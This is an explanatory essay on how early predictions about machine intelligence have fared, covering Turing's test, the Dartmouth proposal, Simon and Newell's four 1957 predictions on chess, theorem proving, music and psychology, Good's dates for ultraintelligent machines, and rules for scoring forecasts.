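# Early claims about machine intelligence: how the predictions fared and what computation explains

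## What was claimed about thinking machines, and how a claim is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Since 1950, people in and around the field have predicted when machines would equal human beings and what would happen then. Many of them also held that thinking is a kind of computation, and a few said the same of the physical world. Most of the early dates have now passed, so those predictions can be checked, though checking them takes more rules than one might expect.

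### Founders and futurists

The founders of artificial intelligence wrote when a computer filled a room and few people had seen one. Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician, proposed the game now called the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) named the field and planned a two-month study by ten people. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College at the time, and Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had already built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote some of the first problem-solving programs, and in 1957 they made four predictions for the next ten years. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) claimed in *Speculations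 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.

The futurists came a generation after the founders and, unlike them, had a long record of falling computer prices. They used trend extrapolation, extending a measured curve into the future. Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist and former student of McCarthy, estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and present-day models of the future stop working. The inventor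 Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history.

The predictions were about different things. Human-level AI usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Good and Vinge wrote about machines more capable than that. Moravec's 1998 prediction gives a date for hardware, and it could come true even if nobody knew how to program the hardware to think.

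### How the machines work

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A symbolic chess program has a description of the board, rules that generate legal moves and a formula for rating positions. The difficulty with this approach is combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth of possibilities as a problem gets longer. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves, 810,000 of four and 729 million of six. To deal with this, programmers used heuristic search, which skips unpromising sequences using rules of thumb.

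A neural network consists of many simple units joined by links of varying strength. Each unit combines the signals it receives and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the strengths a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The idea is as old as symbolic AI. The Dartmouth proposal had a section on "neuron nets", and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

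Today's large language models are neural networks with billions of adjustable connection strengths. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions and solve problems. The trained models converse, write software and prove theorems.

### Three kinds of claim

Some claims name a capability and a date. Turing wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The evidence for such a timeline prediction is a trial held by the date. One trial can settle it if people have agreed in advance on the resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the prediction came true.

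A thesis about the mind, unlike a dated prediction, has no deadline to check it against. According to the computational theory of mind, mental processes such as reasoning and perception are computations. Computational functionalism is the stronger thesis that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for having a mind, including conscious experience. Because no program listing shows which computations a brain runs, both theses need an account of implementation, which explains what it takes for a physical object to run an abstract computation.

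In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) were unusually clear about what evidence would bear on their version of the thesis. They proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores structures of symbols and runs processes that create and change them, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called this an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Programs that succeed at one demanding task after another are evidence that such a system is sufficient. Evidence that it is necessary has to come from psychology, where researchers record people thinking aloud over a problem and then try to write a symbol-manipulating program that goes through the same steps. Neither kind of evidence can show whether it feels like anything to be the program, even if the program matches a person's every step through a logic puzzle, so a success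 for the computational theory of mind is not yet a success for functionalism.

Digital physics is the family of theses that the physical world is fundamentally a discrete computation. Simulation is weak evidence for this, since a program can forecast the weather without the weather being a program. Better evidence would be a discrete theory that reproduced known physics and also predicted some measurable departure from the continuous theories now in use. Turing's remarks on digital computers do not support digital physics. He noted that real switches have intermediate positions, and that treating them as "definitely on or definitely off" is a convenient fiction. He also wrote that, in the universe as a whole, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, whereas reasonably accurate knowledge of a digital computer's state now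 gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state many steps later. One can therefore expect machines to think without supposing that the physical world is a computation.

### Types and methods of prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. That brings in the sceptics, because "machines will never do this" is falsifiable too. They sort predictions into four types:

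- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones, as Turing did.
- Scenarios say what will follow if some condition is met, for instance that human-level AI, once it is cheap and easily copied, will put huge numbers of people out of work.
- Plans say that a certain course of action will reach a goal. The Dartmouth proposal is one, and so is the idea of building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
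- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles, or the field as a whole, for instance that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of what knowledge is.

They also list six methods of making predictions. A causal model derives the result from known causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it; their example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who takes the outside view groups the case with others that look similar and expects the same outcome. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

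Most predictions mix these, which can hide the weak part. An expert may say that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and then use Moore's law to estimate the year. The claim that this much power is enough is still the expert's opinion, even though the curve makes the prediction look objective.

Philosophical arguments often predict less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds used mathematical results to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this does not rule out a program that beats every human in every situation humans will ever face.

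### When expert judgement is worth having

Research on expertise, which Armstrong and colleagues take mainly from the psychologist James Shanteau, suggests that how well experts perform depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well when the thing they judge stays the same, when the task is repeated and can be broken into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Their performance drops steeply when feedback is late or missing. Predicting when AI will arrive has almost every unfavourable feature on Shanteau's list, and its one clearly favourable feature is that everybody expects some errors.

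The Dartmouth group shows how good credentials can mislead. Its members had years of direct feedback about what they could make a computer do, but none about how long it takes to build a thinking machine, since nobody had built one. A forecaster who in 1960 predicted a thinking machine by 1985 would wait up to 25 years for a single result. Collected forecasts are consistent with this, since experts' dates vary about as widely as other people's. Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking the problem into parts, or asking experts for a simple model and then trusting the model over the experts.

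They also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that more money and effort will reliably complete, and managers can estimate it fairly well. Insight needs an idea nobody has had yet. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote, and they ask how anyone would predict when it would be solved.

Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether AI requires new ideas or more powerful computers. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The Dartmouth proposal had already said that the major obstacle was the inability to write the right programs, with machine capacity secondary. Moravec, struggling in the early 1970s to make a computer see in stereo, concluded that the machines were hopelessly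 weak. The price curve of computing can yield a date for AI only if Moravec was right.

### Rules for marking

Scoring should use the author's published words and ignore later explanations, because people misremember their own forecasts in their own favour. Even a single text can contain two deadlines. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in 2023. In the body, he wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", and that window is still open in December 2026. He added the window because the writer Charles Platt had observed that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The window is the fairer deadline to score, and Vinge (2010) stood by it in *The Technological Singularity*. The prediction also covers more than AI, since Vinge allowed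 for superhuman intelligence through biology or through close links between people and computers.

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to scoring a prediction. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. The second forecast doesn't make clear whether a chess program would count, or a program that passed IQ tests and could do nothing else. A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. Otherwise it should be marked "cannot be judged". Turing made both checkable and vague predictions on the same page. Besides the five-minute test, he predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could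 speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, but he did not say whose opinion counted or how to measure it.

A dated prediction is false if the date passes without the event. If the event happens later, the prediction is still false, but the forecaster was right that it would happen and wrong about when. The verdict on a prediction can therefore change over time. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal had been completed. One of those tasks was using language, which machines now do, so that item can now be described as late. A sceptic's claim that machines will never do something has no deadline to miss, but a single counterexample refutes it.

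The scoring of a prediction should also reflect how confident the forecaster was. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. But a forecaster who puts the odds only a little above even should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so this miss counts less against Good than a failed flat assertion would. Open Philanthropy found that most long-range forecasters give no odds. Few studies offer a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people, to show how hard the question was. Without one, a person who predicts only the obvious can seem skilled at forecasting.

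Hindsight bias makes past events seem inevitable. The remedy is to set later events aside and ask whether the evidence at the time supported the prediction, which is a separate question from whether it was accurate. Armstrong and colleagues rate the Dartmouth proposal highly on that test. They judge that it was wildly inaccurate but probably the most reliable-looking estimate available in 1955. Scores also depend on who gives them. Kurzweil rated his own predictions far higher than outside volunteers did. A predictor's reputation can sway outsiders too, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury and asking whether it is still convincing.

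### One prediction, marked twice

Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1980, "Within twenty years computers will translate newspaper articles as well as people do." Suppose also that in 2003 a program first equalled bilingual volunteers at translating French news into English, while professional translators still did better than the program.

| Point to settle | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
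| Deadline | End of 2000 | End of 2004 |
| "People" | Professional translators | Anyone fluent in both languages |
| "Newspaper articles" | Every major pair of languages | One pair is enough |
| Verdict in 2004 | False | True |

The lenient deadline is defensible. "Twenty years" is a round number, and Armstrong and colleagues allowed two extra years on Kurzweil's ten-year predictions, which is the same proportion. They also let their volunteers answer "weakly true" or "weakly false", and many people would choose one of those answers for this forecast.

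Suppose a sceptic wrote in 1980 that no computer would ever translate newspaper articles as well as people do. Under the lenient reading of "people" and "newspaper articles", the optimist is right and the sceptic is refuted in 2003, while under the strict reading the optimist is wrong and the sceptic has not been refuted. A marker comparing the two has to choose one reading before looking at the results and use it for both.

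## Simon and Newell's four predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell based their predictions on a handful of working programs. They had built the most impressive one, the Logic Theorist, with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The program searched for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. According to Doug Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview for the magazine *Omni*, Simon walked into a class in January 1956 and announced that he had built a machine that could think. In an early trial without a computer, Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acted out one routine of the program.

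### The Logic Theorist and the chess program

The problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon chose it because it happened to be on his shelf. A proof in this system is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or a statement that follows from earlier ones by the rules.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or stored theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing variables with other expressions. One axiom is "(p or p) implies p". Replacing "p" with "not-p" gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". In *Principia*, "not-p or not-p" is by definition the same as "p implies not-p", so this substitution proved "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", one of the theorems on the program's list. If no substitution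 worked, the program looked for a stored theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and then tried to prove A. It could repeat this several times, and it stopped if it found nothing.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order and let it reuse whatever it had already proved. It proved 38 of them. About half the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. They then erased the proved theorems and asked for Theorem 2.12, which the program had earlier proved in about ten seconds. It failed, but when they put back one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

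They estimated that their best exhaustive method would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This was their most encouraging evidence, because it suggested that heuristic search could get around combinatorial explosion. But the comparison covered only the best exhaustive method they had thought of. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that by 1991 Simon had to acknowledge faster proof procedures that weren't based on human thinking. He answered that he had been studying the mind, which is a fair defence of the program but doesn't support a forecast about what computers will prove.

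The results also called for caution because the theorems were only about as hard as high-school geometry problems, and the time needed to find a proof rose sharply with each extra step. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the program did find one proof more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's, but that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish a paper listing the program as a co-author. Russell took the news well, writing to Simon that he and Whitehead could have saved ten years of their lives if they had known earlier.

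The evidence on chess was much thinner. By 1957, Newell and Simon, in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, could point to a computer that played "an amateurish game of chess". The program that they wrote with Shaw, which Dr. Dobb's dates to 1959, took more than an hour over each move, and a ten-year-old beat it. (A pretty bright one, Simon told Stewart.)

### The talk and Bellman's reply

Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957 at a banquet in Pittsburgh for the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan things like production schedules. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version, describes the talk as the two men's joint work. They argued that the society's methods suited well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but that executives mostly face problems with vague goals and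 no procedure for solving them. They expected heuristic programs to make it possible to tackle this second kind of problem.

Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints the passage in which Simon listed his evidence. Besides the Logic Theorist, there was a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He then said that within ten years

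- a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer ...".

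Simon concluded that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle every kind of problem people had applied their minds to. Open Philanthropy (2016) points out that this last claim has no date, so it can't be scored as a timeline prediction. In the 1960s, Simon made a similar claim with a timeline of twenty years.

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had invented a planning technique called dynamic programming, objected to Simon and Newell's claims. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with a rule for anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." As Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the letter, his main complaint was that it is "irresponsible" to say machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean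 when applied to machines. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell took him to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They answered that they had given no special definitions because they meant the words exactly as people use them about human behaviour.

That answer is clear but leaves much open. People use "think" about human behaviour without having settled whether the word also applies to a machine that produces the same behaviour by other means. None of the four predictions contains the word, so we can judge them without taking a side.

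Simon told Stewart in 1994 that three of the four predictions had come true within the predicted ten years. He said he had been wrong about chess "by a factor of four", since it would take 40 years for a computer to become champion. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), a correspondence about where the predictions had appeared, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make the same predictions for the same reasons if he were in the same position again.

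In the 1994 interview, Simon quoted the predictions loosely. He said a computer would prove a "significant" theorem, leaving out the requirements that the theorem be new and that the computer discover it. He also changed music of considerable value in the eyes of critics to "music of aesthetic interest". Both changes make the predictions easier to meet. But he also dropped the second half of the psychology prediction, which made that one harder to meet, so the changes look like ordinary forgetting.

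### Chess

When the ten years ended in November 1967, computers were far from winning the world title. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives MacHack VI, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a rating of 1400, the level of a good high-school player. World champions were rated more than 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games. *Retro Computer Chess part 2* gives the program's 1967 tournament record as 3 wins, 3 draws and 12 losses. Chess programs made almost no progress between 1968 and 1973.

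Simon's excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in the effort put into computer chess, and it never came. He was honest about his wrong assumption, but the 1957 prediction did not include it as a condition.

IBM eventually made the effort. Its team had begun with a program called Deep Thought, which was the first to defeat a grandmaster, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. World champion Garry Kasparov easily beat it in a two-game match in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). Its successor, Deep Blue, won the first game of a six-game match against him in Philadelphia in February 1996 but lost the match. In May 1997 it won the return match in New York by 3½ to 2½. In 1994 Simon had revised his estimate to 40 years, which turned out to be almost exactly right.

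The match was not for the world title, so beating Kasparov did not settle whether Deep Blue had become "the world's chess champion". Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an internet forum that October, argued that the prediction had not yet come true. He wrote that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship. Crocker wrongly called Kasparov the champion of FIDE, the international chess federation, which Kasparov had broken with in 1993, but this error doesn't affect his objection about the preliminary rounds.

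Simon and Newell had allowed for a related difficulty with the words "unless the rules bar it from competition". Under a 1993 provision in FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers*, a computer in a human tournament can win only special computer prizes, so a machine that got through the preliminaries in 1997 would presumably not have received the title. The exception doesn't excuse the missed original deadline, because in practice no rule was keeping MacHack out of the championship. But it does mean that the fair test in later years is whether a computer could beat the best human player in a serious match, which Deep Blue did. Crocker's worry about tuning no longer applies either. Google's AlphaZero started from the rules in 2017 and learned by playing itself, so it had no human opponent to be tuned against. Computers are now stronger than people at chess.

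Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that Simon predicted the computer's win at chess but was wrong about how it would happen. He expected programmers to extract experts' rules of thumb and give them to the computer. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation" and was not an AI project in any way.

Simon disputed this. In their part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata observed that Deep Blue ran only twice as fast in 1997 as in 1996. It seriously considered four or five replies in each position, so looking ahead one more move by one side took four or five times as much work, and doubling the speed added only about half a move. Yet every grandmaster watching saw that it played differently. They concluded that most of the improvement came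 from chess knowledge, such as a large library of openings and an ability to value a bishop differently depending on the pawns around it.

The argument is sound, but it explains only how Deep Blue went from losing narrowly to winning narrowly, which is a small part of the progress since MacHack. By their own figures, the machine examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, whereas a human player almost certainly looks at fewer than 1,000. Whatever knowledge it had, it did not choose moves the way Simon thought people do. Seirawan attributed the win to calculating power and Kasparov's poor preparation, and thought a defeat by 2007 was inevitable anyway.

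### An important new theorem

In the talk, Simon used "discover" to describe how the Logic Theorist found proofs of statements that people had already written down. A computer can therefore meet the prediction by finding a proof of someone else's conjecture, as long as the result is new and important.

Simon counted the prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem as fulfilled by 1967, though he named no theorem to Stewart. The Logic Theorist's results don't qualify, even with an elegant new proof, because Whitehead and Russell had published all of the theorems decades earlier. No computer proved an important new theorem in the rest of the decade either.

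The first serious candidate for the theorem Simon and Newell predicted came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the proof of this four-colour theorem to ruling out nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer then worked through. The theorem was undoubtedly new and important, but the idea came from the mathematicians, and Armstrong and colleagues would call the computer's checking grind.

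In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved that they are, a result known as the Robbins conjecture, after searching for about eight days. The program put the steps of the proof together itself, as Simon had in mind. Specialists had failed to solve the problem, but few mathematicians outside the area would have called the result important.

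In 2026 both halves of the prediction about mathematics were fulfilled together. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the sequence. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem about points in the plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

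The most famous results concern prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input, and conjectured that all its nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly one half. The positions of these zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their average spacing. If Riemann was right, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a large number x is off by not much more than the square root of x. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all at most some fixed number less than 1. This would still give a much better bound on the error than mathematicians had been able to prove.

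Hindustan Times (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by one of its models. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, using several checking programs. Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, considers "vastly more important".

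It is unclear how much of the proof Claude discovered, because Lean checks only that the steps are valid, and Alpöge has not said publicly which ideas were whose. His own account is generous to Claude. He wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he was at least keeping up earlier. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to share it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't yet know what it is.

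It is easier to argue that a machine discovered the quasi-Riemann result. OpenAI credits its model with the solution, and the model wrote a 199-page paper that people can read. Keating found many familiar ideas in it, which others had toyed with but never combined. That counts as discovery by any standard we would apply to a human mathematician, since most good theorems come about this way. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell whether that proof contains a new theory or a very large amount of existing technique.

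Judging Simon's prediction doesn't require a precise answer. He said nothing about a computer working alone or inventing a new branch of mathematics, and in 2026 computers supplied a large share of the reasoning behind very important theorems. His prediction therefore came true about 59 years after its deadline. People who made forecasts just before the event expected it to take longer than it did. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

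### Music that critics value

When Simon made this prediction, he had already heard about a computer that composed music. At the University of Illinois, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had programmed the ILLIAC to write the *Illiac Suite*, a piece for string quartet. In the earlier movements, the program generated notes at random and threw out those that broke the rules of counterpoint, which govern how melodies are combined. Simon told his audience in 1957 that "a competent judge" had found the result aesthetically interesting.

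Simon's evidence that the prediction came true is of the same kind. He told Stewart that he had played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and Hiller's later *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without saying what the pieces were, and that the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. When Stewart suggested that this was rather subjective, Simon denied it and pointed out that he had never said the music had to be great.

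Simon had predicted music of "considerable aesthetic value", which is certainly less than greatness, and he sensibly hid the composer's identity from the judges. But if the music only had to be "aesthetically interesting", the prediction was already true when he made it, and he had no need to allow ten years. He must have meant something more. He also chose the judges, and they were musicians, who may find a piece interesting for technical reasons, whereas the prediction required critics. A few private reactions are poor evidence that critics had accepted the music.

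David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, went much further from the 1980s on. His program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, split the scores of a composer such as Bach into fragments, looked for recurring patterns and recombined the fragments into new works in the same style. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach, one by the program and one that the music theorist Steve Larson had written in Bach's style. The listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

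That result is more striking than Simon's, but the audience was guessing who wrote each piece, not judging its quality, and a dull piece can pass for a minor work by Bach. Even where listeners do admire such music, some of the credit belongs to Bach, whose scores supplied the material. Blind tests of the songs that AI systems now produce from a typed request have the same limits, since a listener who can't tell a machine's pop song from a person's may think both are worthless.

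Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to agree, or whether a composer could help the machine by choosing its best output. The evidence Simon offered does not show that the prediction was met by 1967. No later date can be fixed either, because one reader might accept a single admiring review while another might require a place in the concert repertoire. A proper test would have critics rate the quality of machine pieces and human works of known standing without knowing which pieces came from machines.

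### Psychology written as programs

People usually quote the prediction about psychology in a shortened form. In the talk, a theory counted if it was a program or a qualitative statement about the characteristics of programs. Conversable Economist's transcription ends at "qualitative statements". In that form the prediction could hardly fail, because almost any theory in psychology is a qualitative statement about something.

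Newell and colleagues held that a program can be a theory of behaviour in the same sense that a differential equation is a theory of an electrical circuit. Anyone can run the program to see which problems it predicts a person will solve, how the problems will rank in difficulty, and what effect a hint will have. They said that the Logic Theorist's dependence on hints and on the order of its problems was easy to reproduce with people in a laboratory. They admitted that they had not fitted the program to human data and that, with the data then available, they could test it only in broad outline.

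Psychologists showed early signs of taking this up. In the summer of 1958 Newell and Simon ran a training institute in Santa Monica for 17 psychologists and three sociologists. The organisers privately thought learning to program would take a semester. The participants decided to do it in three weeks, and about a third were still working at 1 a.m. one night near the end. One pair got a program running that simulated how a person guesses which of two events will come next, and another pair produced a grammatical English sentence.

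Most psychologists then went on as before. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies that it had carried out no simulations of thinking as late as 1969, although its co-founder George Miller had taught at the summer institute and was as sympathetic to the approach as anyone. The centre's computer ran for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, but debugging and maintenance took up 56 of them. Even in Simon's department, the younger psychologists mostly declined to join in. The approach spread in the late 1970s, when psychologists got computers of their own.

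Simon conceded to Stewart that one could "quibble about the word most", but the prediction was wrong about more than that word. The best evidence comes from his co-author, Newell. In 1973, six years after the deadline, Newell complained that psychologists were still explaining each new phenomenon by asking which of two opposites it belonged to, such as nature or nurture, or serial or parallel. That description hardly fits a field whose theories had become programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also judge that the prediction failed.

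Newell spent his last years trying to make the prediction about psychology come true. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his path from the Logic Theorist to Soar, a single program meant to account for many kinds of thinking. Soar represents knowledge as if-then rules, and when no rule settles what to do next, it treats the difficulty as a new problem to solve. John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, developed a rival called ACT-R, which adds equations for how easily a memory comes to mind and so predicts reaction times as well as answers. Both are theories of the kind Simon and Newell described, and researchers still use them, but they account for a small part of what psychologists publish.

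More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on people's recorded choices in experiments, and some of these networks predict behaviour very well. Each network is a program, but it is doubtful that it is a theory in the 1957 sense. Simon and Newell could list the processes by which the Logic Theorist reached an answer and look for the same processes in a person. With a network of billions of adjusted connections, researchers get a prediction but need a second investigation to explain it.

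The other half of the sentence gives Simon and Newell their best defence. Since the 1970s, research on memory and attention has been full of talk about storage, retrieval, search and limited capacity, and one can read much of it as qualitative statements about programs. On that reading, their prediction came true for cognitive psychology, but late. However, they predicted this for most theories in psychology, and much of the discipline studies personality, social behaviour, child development and mental illness, where theories are mostly verbal claims about causes, tested with statistics.

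Simon's count was three out of four by 1967. Marked by the words of the talk, the count looks like this:

| Prediction | Predicted date | Actual date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | By November 1967 | May 1997, by beating the champion in a match without the title at stake | False; happened about 30 years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | By November 1967 | 2026, after partial cases in 1976 and 1996 | False; happened about 59 years late |
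| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | By November 1967 | No date can be fixed | Not shown by 1967; cannot be judged since |
| Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | By November 1967 | Not yet; arguable for cognitive psychology from the late 1970s | False |

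## Early dates for human-level machines, 1955 to 1973

Each of the four predictions of 1957 was about one feat. Between 1959 and 1970, a few of the founders also predicted when a machine would have the general intelligence of a person, and people still quote those dates as proof that the early field was unrealistic. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found many of the original texts and read the forecasts in context. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

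### The summer at Dartmouth

The Dartmouth proposal contains no date for a thinking machine. McCarthy and colleagues promised "a significant advance" in the summer of 1956 on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems so far reserved for people, and improve themselves. They called their famous statement that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence a conjecture. They meant to work from it and did not say how long it would take to confirm. Armstrong and colleagues write that the tasks proved much harder than the proposers claimed. That is a fair criticism of the proposers' hopes for one summer, but they never claimed that anyone would finish the tasks.

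The proposers' evidence for their promise was mostly their own record. As Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct it, they had often turned complicated problems into simple models and got useful results. Computers were also doing calculations that had once needed highly trained people, and nothing yet suggested that parsing an English sentence would be harder. One visible warning was how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, which the proposer Nathaniel Rochester had helped to design, had 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected intelligence from a machine of that size was assuming that the brain wastes most of its processing.

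McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to cover two months. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble". In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that some invitees never came, that almost all the others stayed only briefly, and that "there was no real joint work". The *Directory of Box A*, a list of papers kept by the participant Ray Solomonoff, is consistent with McCarthy's account. Solomonoff's notes cover separate days, each under one person's name, such as Samuel on 6 August and Minsky on 13 August.

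Only two groups had results from working programs. Newell, Simon and Shaw had the Logic Theorist, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned. McCarthy called the summer's direct scientific result "meager", but he named two later achievements that grew out of it, a program that proved geometry theorems by 1959 and his programming language, Lisp, which he started in 1958.

Strictly, nobody tested the promise, because it depended on a chosen group working together for a summer and the group never did. But this only partly excuses the promise. Muehlhauser reports that at a 2006 conference, McCarthy said the main reason for his disappointment was that AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

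### Good's four dates

I. J. Good committed himself more often than any other founder.

| Year | What Good expected | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 | False |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | False |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before 2001 | False, at odds only somewhat better than even |
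| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | False |

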